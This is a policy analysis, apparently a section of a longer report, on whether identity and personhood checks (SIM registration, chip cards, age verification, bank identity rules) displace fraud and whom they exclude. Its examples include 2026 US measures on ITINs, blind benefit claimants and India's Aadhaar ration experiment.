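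*Ficha técnica sobre la minuta sobre el Padrón Nacional de Usuarios* (2021), by the Mexican digital rights group R3D, says that someone soon breached the database and put it up for sale for 500 pesos, or about $40. An extortionist could then have bought the names and numbers of people to call.

Mexico is now trying again, with registration that began on 9 January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *Mobile line registration in Mexico*. More than half of all numbers were still unregistered a few days before the 30 June deadline, so the regulator extended it, as Telecompaper's *Mexico's CRT confirms extension of mobile line registration deadline* reports. By late August operators had suspended the first 4.4 million lines. *Las telefónicas están diseñadas para conectar, no para suspender millones de líneas* (Gutiérrez, 2026) describes the technical problems this caused. It is too early to tell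 how the new rule will affect extortion.

The most favourable numbers come from the Philippines, where operators cut off unregistered SIM cards in mid-2023. In Manila Bulletin's *SIM registration works, PNP records 42.9% reduction in cybercrime after full implementation* (2024), the police credit the rule with a 42.9% fall in cybercrime. They recorded 14,893 cases from January to July and 6,385 from August to December. However, 42.9% is the second count as a share of the first, not the size of the fall, and the first period is two months longer. The monthly average fell by 40%, from about 2,128 cases to 1,277.

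The 40% fall is large, but it covers only five months, and recorded cases also depend on how many victims go to the police. Registration may not have caused a lasting drop in fraud. Within a year, by June 2024, the Philippine telecoms regulator acknowledged that text scams continued. Inquirer's *SIM registration ‘not silver bullet’ vs text scams* (2024) describes raids on suspected scam centres where the authorities found large numbers of SIM cards, including some registered to false identities. The regulator also warned that scammers were using WhatsApp, Viber, Telegram and Messenger, which the registration law does not cover.

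Biometric Update's *Biometric SIM registration curbs crime in Ghana, not as effective in Nigeria* reports that Ghana's communications minister saw a noticeable drop in SIM fraud after biometric registration began. It also reports that Nigerians worried kidnapping was still rampant despite a similar scheme.

Registration may still help by raising the price of a fake account, as the high prices of Japanese and Australian phone verifications suggest. But Russia also requires identification for a SIM card, and a Russian verification cost only 8 cents. The effect on price probably depends on how well SIM card sellers enforce the rule.

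### Chip cards and online shopping

Payment cards provide the clearest evidence of displacement because the industry counts losses by type of fraud. The data on a magnetic stripe is the same for every purchase, so a criminal who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip uses a secret key to produce a new code for each purchase, so a copied code is useless. But online purchases made by typing in a card number don't use the chip.

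Britain introduced chip cards with PINs between 2003 and 2006. The card industry's annual figures show what happened to losses, in millions of pounds.

| Type of fraud | 2004 | 2008 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | 130 | 170 | 36 |
| Lost and stolen cards | 114 | 54 | 50 |
| Online, phone and mail purchases | 151 | 328 | 221 |
| All card fraud | 505 | 610 | 341 |
| Part of the total that took place abroad | 93 | 230 | 80 |

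Fraud with lost and stolen cards fell by half by 2008, because a thief now needed the PIN. Online, phone and mail fraud more than doubled. Counterfeiting also rose at first, as criminals copied the magnetic stripes on British cards and used the duplicates abroad. The cards still had stripes so that they would work in countries without chip readers.

By 2011 total losses were 32% lower than in 2004. Chips alone had moved much of the fraud to new routes, and someone who judged them in 2008 would have concluded that they had failed. Losses fell after more countries adopted chip readers and banks and shops added checks to online purchases.

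The United States switched to chip cards later. From October 2015, a shop that couldn't read chips generally had to cover the cost of counterfeit fraud, which gave it a reason to buy new terminals. According to the Federal Reserve's payments study, in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote card fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion.

Some of that rise would have happened anyway, because Americans were buying more online. Online retail sales grew by about 15% in 2016. If remote fraud had grown at the same rate, it would have reached

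$3.40 billion × 1.15 = $3.91 billion.

Actual remote fraud was $0.66 billion higher. In-person fraud had fallen by $0.77 billion, so on this assumption about 86% of the saving reappeared as remote fraud in the first year. The estimate is crude, because in-person fraud might have kept rising without chips, in which case the saving was larger, and remote fraud might have outgrown online shopping for reasons unrelated to chips. Still, the raw increase of $1.17 billion overstates displacement, since nearly half of it would be expected from growth in online shopping.

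### Age checks and VPNs

Age checks on pornography sites are closer to a personhood credential, since a visitor has to prove one fact before entering the site. By January 2026, 25 American states had active age-verification laws, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). The Supreme Court upheld the Texas law six to three in June 2025, so such laws are likely to remain.

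The easiest way around age checks is a virtual private network (VPN), which sends a user's traffic through a computer elsewhere, so someone in Texas can appear to be in a place with no age-check law. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) tested 154 adult websites with two commercial VPN services. Only one site appeared to detect and block both services. Two others asked every visitor for proof of age, regardless of apparent location. A VPN would therefore get a user past the check on nearly all the sites.

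In a 2025 study of Google searches, David Lang and colleagues measured how Americans responded to the laws. They compared each state that introduced a law with a weighted mix of states that had not. Within three months, searches for Pornhub, which blocked visitors in many of these states, fell by 51% relative to that mix. Searches for XVideos, a rival that did not comply, rose by 48%, and searches for VPNs rose by 24%.

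This design is much stronger than a before-and-after count, because a nationwide change would also affect the comparison group. But the percentages can't be added together, since they start from different numbers of searches. A 48% rise for one site need not cancel a 51% fall for another. The search data also don't include users' ages, and an adult who used a VPN to avoid uploading a driving licence had not defeated the law's purpose of keeping children out.

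VPN use jumped similarly in Britain when its checks began on 25 July 2025. The regulator, Ofcom, reported that daily users of VPN apps rose from about 650,000 to more than 1.4 million in mid-August, then fell to around 900,000 by November. The fall may have come from people who had only tried a VPN out of curiosity or had found sites that didn't check.

Displacement also creates pressure to extend the rules. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) warns that lawmakers may be tempted to ban VPNs, which many employees use to reach their employer's systems, or Tor, a network for anonymous browsing. A government that required personhood credentials on social media could face the same temptation. If a service required a credential from every user, wherever they were, using a VPN would not get around the check, but the service would have to accept credentials from people in many countries.

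### Where bank fraud went

Besides hiring a money mule, a fraudster who can't open a bank account with a stolen passport can also invent a customer. This synthetic identity may combine a real Social Security number, often a child's, with a false name and date of birth. A first application for credit may be rejected but still create a file at a credit bureau. The fraudster borrows and repays small amounts for months or years until lenders offer much more, then borrows all of it at once and disappears.

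Two features of the American system made this easier. In 2011 the government began assigning Social Security numbers at random, so a number no longer shows roughly where and when the holder got it. And until 2020 banks had no quick electronic way to check with the government whether a name, number and date of birth matched. TransUnion, a credit bureau, estimated that American lenders faced $3.3 billion in possible losses from suspected synthetic identities at the end of 2024. The true figure is hard to know, because a lender may record a synthetic borrower as an ordinary customer who failed to pay, and no real person with that name will complain.

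Fraudsters can also take over an account that an honest customer opened. They might trick the customer into revealing a login code, or persuade a phone company to move the customer's number to a new SIM card and receive the code themselves. In November 2025 the FBI reported more than 5,100 complaints since January about criminals who had posed as financial institutions to take over accounts. Losses exceeded $262 million, or about $51,000 per complaint. Identity checks at account opening would not have stopped these criminals, because the real customers had already passed them.

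In Britain, members of the fraud-data group Cifas recorded more than 74,000 account takeovers in 2024, up 76% in a year. Almost half involved phone or other telecoms accounts. Identity fraud also rose, by about 5% to nearly 250,000 cases. It should have fallen if tighter checks had simply moved fraudsters from false applications to takeovers. Displacement may explain part of the increase in takeovers, but it can't explain why both types of fraud increased.

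A fraudster may also persuade the customer to send the money themselves. For instance, a caller claims to be from the bank's security team and says the customer must move their savings to a "safe" account. The bank sees the right person, on their usual phone, making a payment they intend to make. British banks call this authorised push payment fraud. According to UK Finance, their trade body, it cost victims £451 million in 2024, compared with £722 million for fraud that the customer did not authorise. Losses from authorised payments had fallen from a peak of £583 million in 2021, but in the first half of 2025 they rose 12% from a year earlier, to £257.5 million.

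The available data don't show whether better identity checks pushed fraudsters towards these scams, which rely on deceiving customers. British banks only began publishing figures for authorised payment fraud in 2017, so there are no earlier figures to compare. Other changes also helped scammers. Bank transfers that arrive within seconds, introduced in 2008, let them move money before the victim noticed, and social media and messaging apps made it easy to reach victims.

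American figures suggest that fraud losses have grown strongly for reasons other than identity checks. The Federal Trade Commission found that consumers reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, 25% more than in 2023. The number of reports barely changed, but the share of people who reported losing money rose from 27% to 38%. The FBI, which counts online crime separately, recorded losses of $16.6 billion, up 33%. The main requirements of the CIP rule had hardly changed since banks began to comply in 2003. Banks have tightened their own checks since then, but such gradual change is unlikely to explain so sharp a rise in one year.

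The evidence that fraud moved is strong for payment cards and weaker for bank accounts. Identity checks probably made account takeovers and scams relatively more attractive, but cheap communication and instant payments would have made them grow anyway.

### The routes a personhood credential would leave open

Suppose a forum starts requiring a personhood credential and allows one account per credential. A spammer who used to buy phone verifications for a few cents can no longer create a thousand accounts that way. One of several possible responses is to rent credentials from real people.

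**Taking over verified accounts.** When new accounts are hard to get, existing ones become more valuable. If a thief tricks Ana into revealing her forum password, the thief can post from an account that has passed the check. Ana can't open another, because her nullifier would show the forum that she already has one. She has to recover the old account, and the thief may try to abuse the recovery process too. The forum could ask for a fresh proof from her credential at every login, which would stop someone who has only the password. It wouldn't stop a caller who persuades Ana to approve the login on her phone, much as scammers persuade bank customers to approve payments.

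**Posting AI output from a real person's account.** A campaign that posts 10,000 AI-written comments a day from 1,000 accounts could try to post them through 20 supporters' accounts instead. Each supporter would have to post 500 a day, which an ordinary posting limit would block. With a limit of 20 posts a day each, they could post 400 comments, or 4% of the original number. The credential would still help here, because a posting limit works much better when nobody can open a thousand accounts.

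How easily an attacker can move to a service that doesn't check identity depends on what they want. A romance scammer can use any dating site with enough lonely people on it, but someone who wants to rig a vote on a particular forum has to get into that forum. Checks by a single service should therefore displace the scammer much more easily than the vote-rigger. South Korean commenters who wanted to insult a celebrity could do it on a foreign site, although perhaps with fewer Korean readers.

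The forum itself may also leave a weaker route open. If it accepts a text-message code from anyone without a credential, spammers will sign up that way. British banks had this problem when they kept the magnetic stripe so that cards would work abroad, and criminals went on copying it. Removing the weaker route would shut out honest people who can't get a credential, so a service may have to keep it and limit what accounts without one can do.

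### When displacement still leaves a gain

Displacement rarely has to reach zero for a check to be worthwhile. Let H be the yearly harm that the check stops on the route it protects. Let s be the harm that reappears on other routes, as a share of H, and let C be everything the check costs, including the time and privacy of honest users and the harm to people it wrongly rejects. The check leaves a net gain if

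H × (1 − s) > C.

Suppose that each year the credential prevents $800,000 of harm from fake accounts on the forum and costs $200,000. If $300,000 of harm reappears through account takeovers and on other sites, society is $300,000 better off. If $700,000 reappears, society is $100,000 worse off, even though fake accounts on the forum fall by the same amount.

s depends on how many offenders move and how much damage they do afterward. If half of the spammers give up and the rest do half as much damage elsewhere, s is 25%. But if half of them switch to taking over accounts and each does three times as much damage as before, s is 150%, and the check causes a loss even if it costs nothing to run. AI could raise s by making it cheaper to write persuasive messages to thousands of account holders.

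A service that counts only its own fake accounts will therefore overestimate the benefit. It would also need to track takeovers of verified accounts, and other services would need to report whether their own abuse had increased. They could compare totals without linking any one person's pseudonyms. Governments or platforms could introduce credentials in some places before others, giving researchers the comparison group that banking never provided. They should also keep measuring for several years. In the rough American estimate, s was 86% in the first year of chip cards, but Britain's card losses were above their old level four years into its switch and well below it three years later.

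## Who is left out when a service asks for papers?

Identity checks exclude honest people who have no official document or have one that the checker won't accept. They also exclude people who hold valid papers but can't get through the process or are afraid to try. Accepting more kinds of documents would help someone with an unusual ID card, but it wouldn't help a person without papers or a blind applicant who can't line up a camera.

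### People with no official document

More than 800 million people, about one in ten worldwide, have no official proof of identity, according to a World Bank article on the site of eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade. The estimate was just over a billion for 2017 and about 850 million for 2021, the figure Adler and colleagues used. The drop between those two estimates is hard to interpret because the World Bank changed its methods and data, as Biometric Update's *Global estimate for people without ID reduced to 850M* explains.

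Many of the 800 million people without legal identity are children whose births were never registered, according to Biometric Update's *New World Bank data shows 800M people worldwide still lack legal identity*. In low- and middle-income countries, 95% of adults have an ID, but Biometric Update's *Major financial inclusion progress made since 2011, World Bank says* lists eight African countries, including Uganda, Tanzania and Mozambique, where fewer than 70% of people do. An issuer that required a state ID in those countries would turn away more than three in ten people. The most common obstacles to getting an ID are cost and travel.

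UNESCAP's *Global Progress in Identification* reports that 2.9 billion people lack a digital ID for remote transactions, more than three times the number with no official proof of identity at all. It adds that exclusion falls hardest on women, rural people and the less educated. An issuer that enrolled people only through state apps would therefore shut out many who have a valid physical ID.

Missing papers also keep people out of banks, though lack of money keeps out more. In the World Bank's 2021 Global Findex survey, about a quarter of adults without an account cited missing documents as one reason, while 62% cited a lack of money. In the United States, the FDIC's 2023 household survey found that 4.2% of households, or about 5.6 million, had no bank account. The reason they cited most often was not having enough money to meet a minimum balance. A free personhood credential would have no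 minimum balance, so it could reach some people whom banks don't, but it would still need a way to enrol those without documents.

### How tax numbers and consular cards came to open accounts

Many undocumented immigrants in the United States have a foreign passport, a card from their country's consulate or an American tax number, but lack permission to live or work there. Whether they can open a bank account depends on which of these the bank accepts.

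The Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, created the Individual Taxpayer Identification Number (ITIN) in 1996 for people who have to file an American tax return but can't get a Social Security number. An ITIN doesn't show that its holder may live or work in the country, and the government doesn't intend it as identification outside the tax system. But the CIP rule also lets foreigners give a taxpayer number, and, as FinCEN (2026) acknowledges in its June advisory, the regulations use the tax code's definition of that number, which includes ITINs.

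Mexico's consulates have long issued an identity card, the matrícula consular, to Mexicans abroad, and they promoted it heavily in the United States after the attacks of September 2001. Wells Fargo began accepting it in November 2001. The final customer identification program (CIP) rule of 2003 allowed foreigners to use any government document that has a photograph and shows nationality or residence, which covers the matrícula without naming it. An FBI official told Congress in June 2003 that the card was not reliable identification. The Treasury invited public comments on the rule that summer and left it unchanged.

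Critics still object to that decision. The Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration, argues in *Big Banks and the U.S. Treasury Have Been Enabling Illegal Immigration* that banks and the government have allowed this for two decades. Supporters argued at the time that workers who carried their wages in cash were easy to rob. Neither an ITIN nor a consular card has ever entitled anyone to an account, so each bank could decide whether to accept them, and many accepted both.

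### What changed in 2026

Five measures in 2026 put pressure on this arrangement, though only the last would forbid anything.

| Measure | What it requires | What it leaves optional |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14406, 19 May | The Treasury must issue an advisory and propose stricter due diligence rules | Agencies need only consider changing the CIP rule to account for consular cards |
| Joint advisory, 5 June | Nothing new from banks | Whether a bank treats an ITIN as a sign of risk |
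| Consumer credit statement, 8 June | Nothing, since it has no legal force | Whether a lender counts possible deportation against an applicant |
| Information-sharing guidance, 12 June | Nothing, since sharing is voluntary | Whether banks tell each other about suspected fraud |
| FinCEN proposal, 17 November | If adopted, banks could not accept an ITIN in place of a Social Security number for a business's owner | Whether to ask about the owner's immigration status when other risks warrant it |

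The executive order instructed agencies, not banks. The White House called for the advisory within 60 days and the proposed rule within 90, but the rule came about three months late. The White House also told banking regulators to issue guidance on the credit risk of lending to people without work authorisation, and three did so in July.

FinCEN issued the 5 June advisory with the FDIC, the OCC and the credit union regulator. The agencies "encouraged" banks to assess whether an ITIN might be a relevant risk factor when a customer offers one instead of a Social Security number or work permit. They added that no single warning sign is decisive and that the list does not change anyone's legal duties. But some of the signs also fit ordinary customers. One is a customer who works in farming, construction, domestic service, hospitality or staffing, opens an account with an ITIN, and does little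 with it except send money abroad. A hotel cleaner who supports her parents could fit that description as easily as someone acting as a front for payroll fraud.

The 12 June guidance concerned section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, which protects banks from liability when they share information about suspected crime. The guidance clarified that banks may share it in real time, according to Orrick's *FinCEN issues updated guidance for financial institutions* (2026). The U.S. Treasury presented the guidance purely as an anti-fraud measure. ABC News' *Treasury expands bank data-sharing rules tied to Trump immigration crackdown* (2026) treated the guidance and the advisory as one package, in which a customer's use of an ITIN could become a reason to share information. The two documents are separate, but a bank that reads them together could easily reach the same conclusion.

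FinCEN's November proposal is firmer but narrower. According to WilmerHale, it would ban ITINs only when a bank identifies the owners of a business customer. A woman with a cleaning company could still open a personal account with her ITIN, but the bank could no longer accept it in place of a Social Security number when recording her as the company's owner. The executive order had asked for rules about the immigration status of "account holders" in general. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and consular cards remain acceptable under the CIP rule in the meantime.

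### The government's reasons and the objections

The government gives two main reasons, crime and bad loans. The executive order links weak customer checks to terrorism, drug trafficking and human trafficking, and cites an analysis of Chinese networks that used foreign passport holders' accounts to launder more than $312 billion. It also warns that borrowers who might be deported could lose the wages they need to repay their loans. In Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the November proposal would cut unnecessary burdens and give banks more flexibility against cartels that prey on law-abiding businesses and workers.

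FinCEN has good evidence of payroll fraud. Banks reported more than $2.5 billion of suspicious activity linked to off-the-books payroll schemes in 2025. In these schemes, a labour broker sets up a shell company, cashes cheques from building firms and pays the workers in cash, so nobody withholds payroll tax. In April 2026, a court sentenced two organisers of a scheme whose shell companies had cashed about $89 million in cheques and cost the government more than $38 million. FinCEN also describes workers who used stolen Social Security numbers, which can leave the real owners with higher tax bills or without benefits.

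These cases are much weaker evidence that an ITIN is a useful warning sign. A worker with a stolen Social Security number doesn't need an ITIN, and the laundering networks in the executive order relied on foreign passports. FinCEN does report that some brokers opened accounts with an ITIN, but we can't tell from that how many ordinary ITIN holders a bank would have to investigate to find one broker.

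There are more than five million active ITINs. *Federal Attack on Immigrant Banking and Credit*, by the advocacy group National Consumer Law Center, points out that many people hold one lawfully, such as spouses of American citizens, visiting researchers and survivors of domestic violence with special immigration status. A bank that turned away all ITIN holders would refuse these people too, and could face lawsuits for discrimination.

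The worry about loans has some basis, since a deported worker loses an American wage. But NCLC cites research in which ITIN holders defaulted less often than borrowers with Social Security numbers. ABC News also reports an Urban Institute estimate of only 5,000 to 6,000 ITIN mortgages, compared with the millions of mortgages written each year. Even so, Volkova (2026), in *CFPB, Fincen guidance casts a pall over ITIN lending*, reported that the June documents could discourage banks from making these loans.

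Banks had lobbied for months against a requirement to collect citizenship information, and they avoided it. Bessent told them that "the advisory does not ask banks to become immigration officers", but Nicholas Anthony of the libertarian Cato Institute told ABC News that officials "are trying to get as close to the line as possible". Compliance Alliance's *FinCEN Advisory Raises Screening, Fair Banking Concerns* describes a similar fear among banks of becoming immigration screeners. Immigration advocates warned that requiring banks to collect citizenship data would push undocumented people out of the banking system.

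Pressure on ITINs may also encourage the identity theft that FinCEN wants to stop. An immigrant who opens an account with an ITIN gives the bank a real name and a number on file with the tax agency. If banks stop accepting ITINs, some people will go back to cash and some may buy a stolen Social Security number. No study has yet measured how many would do either, but similar displacement followed other identity checks.

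### Have banks closed accounts?

President Donald Trump was blunter than the regulators, promising that accounts used to enable illegal immigration "will be shut down", according to Latin Times' *Trump Moves to Restrict Financial Access for Undocumented Migrants* (2026). CBS News' *Bessent says Trump admin. is cracking down on undocumented immigrants' use* reports that Bessent told Arizona bankers in August that the administration wouldn't allow the risks posed by serving "illegal aliens". A compliance officer who had read both the advisory and the speeches might well treat an optional step as the safe one. Sanneh (2026), in *Compliance expectations muddied with immigration advisory*, found that smaller banks were particularly uncertain.

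Berry (2026), in *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown*, reported that more than 20,000 consumers had abruptly lost their accounts in recent months. Experts believed that banks were responding to immigration policy. That is a reasonable guess, but banks also close accounts over suspected fraud, and the total doesn't separate closures by cause. If 20,000 closed accounts had each belonged to a different ITIN holder, that would be 0.4% of active ITINs.

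Better numbers will be hard to get. Banks have not historically collected citizenship data, so even they can't count how many undocumented customers they have dropped. They also don't have to give customers a reason for closing an account. Pratt (2026), in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure*, notes that regulators let banks explain a closure as long as they don't reveal a suspicious activity report. A count of closed accounts would also miss people whom banks refused at the counter and people who heard the news and never applied.

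Most of the reasons for checking immigration status don't apply to a personhood credential. An issuer lends no money, so it doesn't need to know whether the holder will have a job next year. An undocumented immigrant is as much a person as anyone else, and a foreign passport with a valid digital signature is good evidence that its holder is a person. A government that issued the credential could still restrict it to citizens or legal residents, or could press private issuers to drop certain documents, as it has now pressed banks. American banks accepted ITINs for more than twenty years, and the advisory made them a possible warning sign without changing the CIP rule.

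### When valid papers are not enough

Blind people usually have the papers, but many identity checks require them to use a camera and a screen. In *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, Oommen and Sharma (2026) studied how blind and low-vision Americans cope with identity checks for government benefits. They analysed 219 Reddit posts and interviewed 16 people, 11 of them totally blind. All 13 interviewees included in their summary table had trouble logging in, and nine described the identity check itself as inaccessible.

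Most of the failures were mundane. One woman had to leave the Social Security website to get a code from her email. By the time she returned, the page had reset, and when she tried again it sent a new code. A man steadied his phone at elbow height to photograph his ID, then used text-recognition software to check whether he had photographed the right side. Another participant never managed to take a photograph that the automated quality check accepted, and lost access to benefit letters. The system gave no explanation that a screen reader could read and offered no other way to get access.

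Visiting an office didn't solve the problem. The terminals had no braille or raised buttons, so participants had to bring a friend to read the screen. One described having to say "my social security out loud" within earshot of the waiting room, which exposed the number the check was meant to protect. Oommen and Sharma argue that this is typical, because people who can't use the official route adopt workarounds that make them less secure.

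Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common these problems are, and many of the Reddit complaints about logins could have come from anyone. One participant found registration difficult but had no trouble with the Social Security site afterwards. But the study explains convincingly how the failures happen, because the participants describe them step by step and several designs assume that the user can see.

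Tighter rules can remove the ways of verifying identity that do work. In early 2025 the Social Security Administration announced that many people who couldn't verify their identity online would have to do so in person, while it was also closing field offices. After protests it exempted applications for disability benefits, supplemental income and Medicare. Telephone checks were the most accessible option for several participants, but AI voice cloning now threatens these checks too. Ten of the 13 people in the summary table worried about AI and fraud, though some of them also relied on AI to read their documents to them.

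A personhood credential could cause the same problems at enrolment and again at each use. A surprise face check meant to catch people who rent out their credentials would also interrupt a blind person whose helper is holding the phone, and the blind person would probably have more trouble with it than someone renting out a credential.

Records can also be wrong. One Reddit user lost all benefits after the government mistakenly recorded them as dead. Under NIST's rule against enrolling anyone listed as dead, the same error could stop a living person from proving their personhood.

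### Fingerprints and food in Jharkhand

The best evidence on how a compulsory check harms honest people comes from food rations in India. The government supplies grain to ration shops, which sell it cheaply to poor households, but some of the grain never reaches those households. To reduce this leakage, the state of Jharkhand installed devices that checked a customer's fingerprint against Aadhaar, India's national identity database. One member of the household had to pass the check before the family could collect its grain.

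For *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020), Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar persuaded the state to introduce the fingerprint devices in random order. The experiment covered 132 sub-districts with about 15 million beneficiaries. A lottery chose 87 sub-districts to start first, and the other 45 continued without the fingerprint requirement for the time being. With so many sub-districts assigned at random, a consistent difference between the groups was very likely due to the devices.

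The fingerprint requirement by itself did not reduce leakage. It would have stopped shopkeepers from inventing customers, but most of the leakage seems to have come from shopkeepers giving real customers less than the full ration. The requirement couldn't prevent that, because a fingerprint showed only that a customer had come to the shop, not how much grain they received.

The requirement did hurt some genuine recipients. About 23% of households had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card before the experiment began, and the value of the food they received fell by 10%. Spread over all households, that is a loss of

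0.23 × 10% = 2.3%.

A 2.3% drop in an average is easy to overlook, and the researchers found no significant change for the typical household. They saw the harm only because they looked separately at the people most likely to fail the check. A service that tracks only its overall pass rate could miss the same kind of harm.

Leakage did fall later. In mid-2017 the state began using the devices' records to work out how much grain each shop should still have, and cut new deliveries sharply to match. Most of the saving came from reduced leakage, but between a fifth and a third came from households receiving less grain. Some shopkeepers no longer had the grain shown in the records, so their customers went short. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the first result, because the state made the change everywhere at once.

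Whether the whole reform was worthwhile depends on how you weigh a rupee of stolen grain against a rupee of food that a poor family doesn't get. Most people would give the family's food more weight. The state could probably have had much of the benefit without depriving poor families of food, since the savings came from tracking the grain.

### Whom each design would exclude

The proposed credentials rely on different evidence, so each would leave out different people.

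| | State documents | Iris or face scans | Phone numbers and existing accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No official document | Excluded | Can enrol if they can reach a scanner | Often excluded, because many countries require ID for a SIM card or bank account |
| Document not accepted | Depends on the issuer's list | Can enrol | Can enrol if a bank or phone company has already accepted them |
| Valid document, but the process fails or frightens them | Blind people who can't photograph an ID; people with errors in official records; people who fear the state | People whose irises or faces won't scan; people who refuse | People who share a phone, can't catch a code in time or have just lost an account |

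The European wallets can enrol only people whom a member state has registered, which is no obstacle for most Europeans. Websites can't trace the credential, but that won't reassure someone who avoids the authorities, because the state knows who holds it. Immigrants in the United States may similarly worry that their bank will pass its records to immigration enforcement.

World's Orb scans irises and needs no papers, which is its greatest strength here. An undocumented immigrant or a villager whose birth was never registered can in principle enrol as easily as anyone else. But some eye conditions leave no readable iris, so iris scans could exclude some of the same blind people who struggle with documents. Fingerprint scans have a comparable problem with people whose hands are worn from manual work. Other people could be scanned but refuse, for religious reasons or because they can't change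 their irises if the data leaks. The scanner may also be far away, and travel already stops many people from getting an ordinary ID.

A scheme that accepts existing bank or phone accounts as proof of personhood spares most people a new identity check, but it excludes people whom banks and phone companies have already refused. If a bank closes an immigrant's account, that person could lose a way to prove personhood as well as a place to keep money.

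World ID and the European wallets also require a phone. According to the World Bank's 2025 Findex report, about 1.3 billion adults had no financial account in 2024. About 900 million of them owned a mobile phone and about 530 million owned a smartphone, so roughly 400 million had no phone and 770 million had no smartphone. Banks have already failed to reach largely the same people, and a new credential that requires a smartphone would mostly miss them again.

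Accepting several kinds of evidence would exclude fewer people, because someone who fails one check may pass another. But it would also loosen the limit on accounts per person. Letting people vouch for applicants they know could cover some of those who would fail every other check.

### It depends on what the credential unlocks

Failing a check can be a nuisance or a disaster, depending on what the service provides. Someone who can't reach an Orb misses out on Tinder's free profile boosts, a very small loss, while a family in Jharkhand that couldn't pass the fingerprint check lost food. One useful way to estimate the harm is to multiply the number of people who fail by the share of them who have no other way to get the service, and then by what each of them loses.

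Suppose a million people use a service and 2% of them, or 20,000 people, can't get a credential. If the service is a forum that lets everyone read and asks for a credential only to vote in polls, those people just can't vote. If it is a benefit office that pays $800 a month, and a quarter of the 20,000 can't get help any other way, then 5,000 people lose a total of $4 million a month. The check is equally accurate in both cases. Improving it so that only 1% fail would halve the loss, but so would an alternative route that helped half of those 5,000 people.

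Optional credentials are therefore much less dangerous, provided that people can practically refuse them. The government benefits in Oommen and Sharma's study were formally optional, since nobody has to claim them, but one participant, asked about the system's security, said, "Do I think it's secure? No. Do I have a choice? No." Employees of the financial firms that plan to keep Orbs in their offices may also feel they have no choice if their manager asks them to enrol.

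A credential can also become compulsory in practice without a law requiring it. If 95% of a forum's members have one, the forum has good reason to suspect the rest and limit what they can do. This suspicion is hard to argue against because it is partly justified, since some of those without the credential will be spammers. No rule bans ITINs for personal bank accounts, but banks may be starting to treat customers who use them with similar suspicion.

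A service could reasonably ask for a credential when being excluded does people little harm and fake accounts do a lot of damage, as with online polls or free trials. The case is much weaker for food, medical care, wages or a basic bank account. Providers of these usually need to know who the person is anyway, so proof of personhood would add little. The people most likely to fail the check are also often the ones who need the service most.

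## Can lower tiers, vouching and other evidence let people in?

Banks have mostly dealt with honest people who lack identity papers by offering them accounts with low limits, which rise when the customer brings better evidence. Regulators call this tiered due diligence. The limits restrict how much dirty money can pass through an account even when the bank hardly knows the customer.

### India's small accounts

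In India, someone with no accepted identity document can ask for a "small account". Under the current rules of the Reserve Bank of India (2025), the applicant hands over a signed photograph of themselves, then signs or leaves a thumbprint in front of a bank officer, who certifies having seen it. Nothing in this process proves the applicant's name. In return, the account has tight limits:

- no more than 100,000 rupees (a little over $1,000) may come in each year;
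- no more than 10,000 rupees may go out each month;
- the balance may not exceed 50,000 rupees, though welfare payments may take it higher.

The account runs for 12 months. The bank can extend it for another 12 if the holder shows that they have applied for an accepted document, such as a voter card. The account can't receive money from abroad until the bank has fully identified the holder. The bank must also do a full check if it suspects money laundering.

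A criminal would need at least 100 of these accounts to launder 10 million rupees a year, and someone would have to appear before an officer to open each one. How well the cap works therefore depends on how well the bank can recognise a person who comes back to open another account.

India also lets people open an account remotely with a code sent to the phone number on their Aadhaar record. The customer's deposit accounts together may hold no more than 100,000 rupees, and the bank must close the account after a year if it hasn't done a full check. The customer must declare that they have no other account of this kind anywhere, and the bank flags the account in a registry that other banks use. This is about as close as a banking rule comes to limiting each person to one credential, although it relies partly on the customer's word.

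### Mexico's account levels

Mexico sets its limits in investment units, whose value rises with inflation. The table combines the rules compiled by the official gazette, the Diario Oficial de la Federación (2022), with a level added in 2026. Dollar amounts use June 2026 values from a bulletin by a state finance ministry, the Secretaría de Finanzas de Guanajuato (2026).

| Level | Most that can come in each month | Main evidence for an individual |
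|---|---|---|
| 1 | 750 units, about $380 | Name and date of birth |
| 2 | 3,000 units, about $1,500 | Name, date of birth and address, with an official document or a check against the population register |
| 2 Bis | 15,000 units, about $7,700, of which 3,000 units in cash | Official ID and proof of address |
| 3 | 10,000 units, about $5,100 | Full personal details and an official ID, but no copies on file |
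| 4 | No limit | A complete file |

Level 4 is the traditional account, according to El Cronista's *BBVA México bloqueará las tarjetas de débito de estos clientes*. Level 2 Bis is for small shops. A shopkeeper can open one online without a tax number, according to *Celebra ABM medidas anunciadas por Banco de México* (2026), a statement from the banks' trade group, Asociación de Bancos de México. Its limit is higher than level 3's, but most of the money has to arrive electronically, which leaves a record. Few shops will have one yet, because banks have 18 months from July 2026 to adapt, according to Suprema Corte's *Síntesis del Diario Oficial de la Federación* (2026).

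Mexican banks can also rely on people who know the customer. If a customer's only identity document has crossings-out or alterations, the bank must get two personal references and two from banks or businesses, and must contact the people who gave them before opening the account.

### More accounts, many of them unused

Account ownership rose in both India and Mexico. In the World Bank's Global Findex surveys, the share of Indian adults with an account went from 35% in 2011 to 80% in 2017 and 89% in 2024. In Mexico, which introduced its account levels in 2011, the share rose from 27% that year to about half of adults a decade later.

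It's hard to say how much of this the tiers caused. In 2014 India also began a huge campaign, Jan Dhan, to open accounts with no minimum balance, and Aadhaar made the ordinary identity check much easier. Mexico had tiers without a campaign on that scale, and account ownership grew more slowly there. Tiers probably help most when something else gives people a reason to open an account.

Many of the new accounts sat idle. In 2017, 48% of Indian account holders had made no deposit or withdrawal in the past year, and in 2021 the figure was still 35%. Money-mule recruiters can cheaply buy accounts that their owners don't need. Handing out personhood credentials before many services accept them could create a similar supply of unused credentials that can be bought cheaply.

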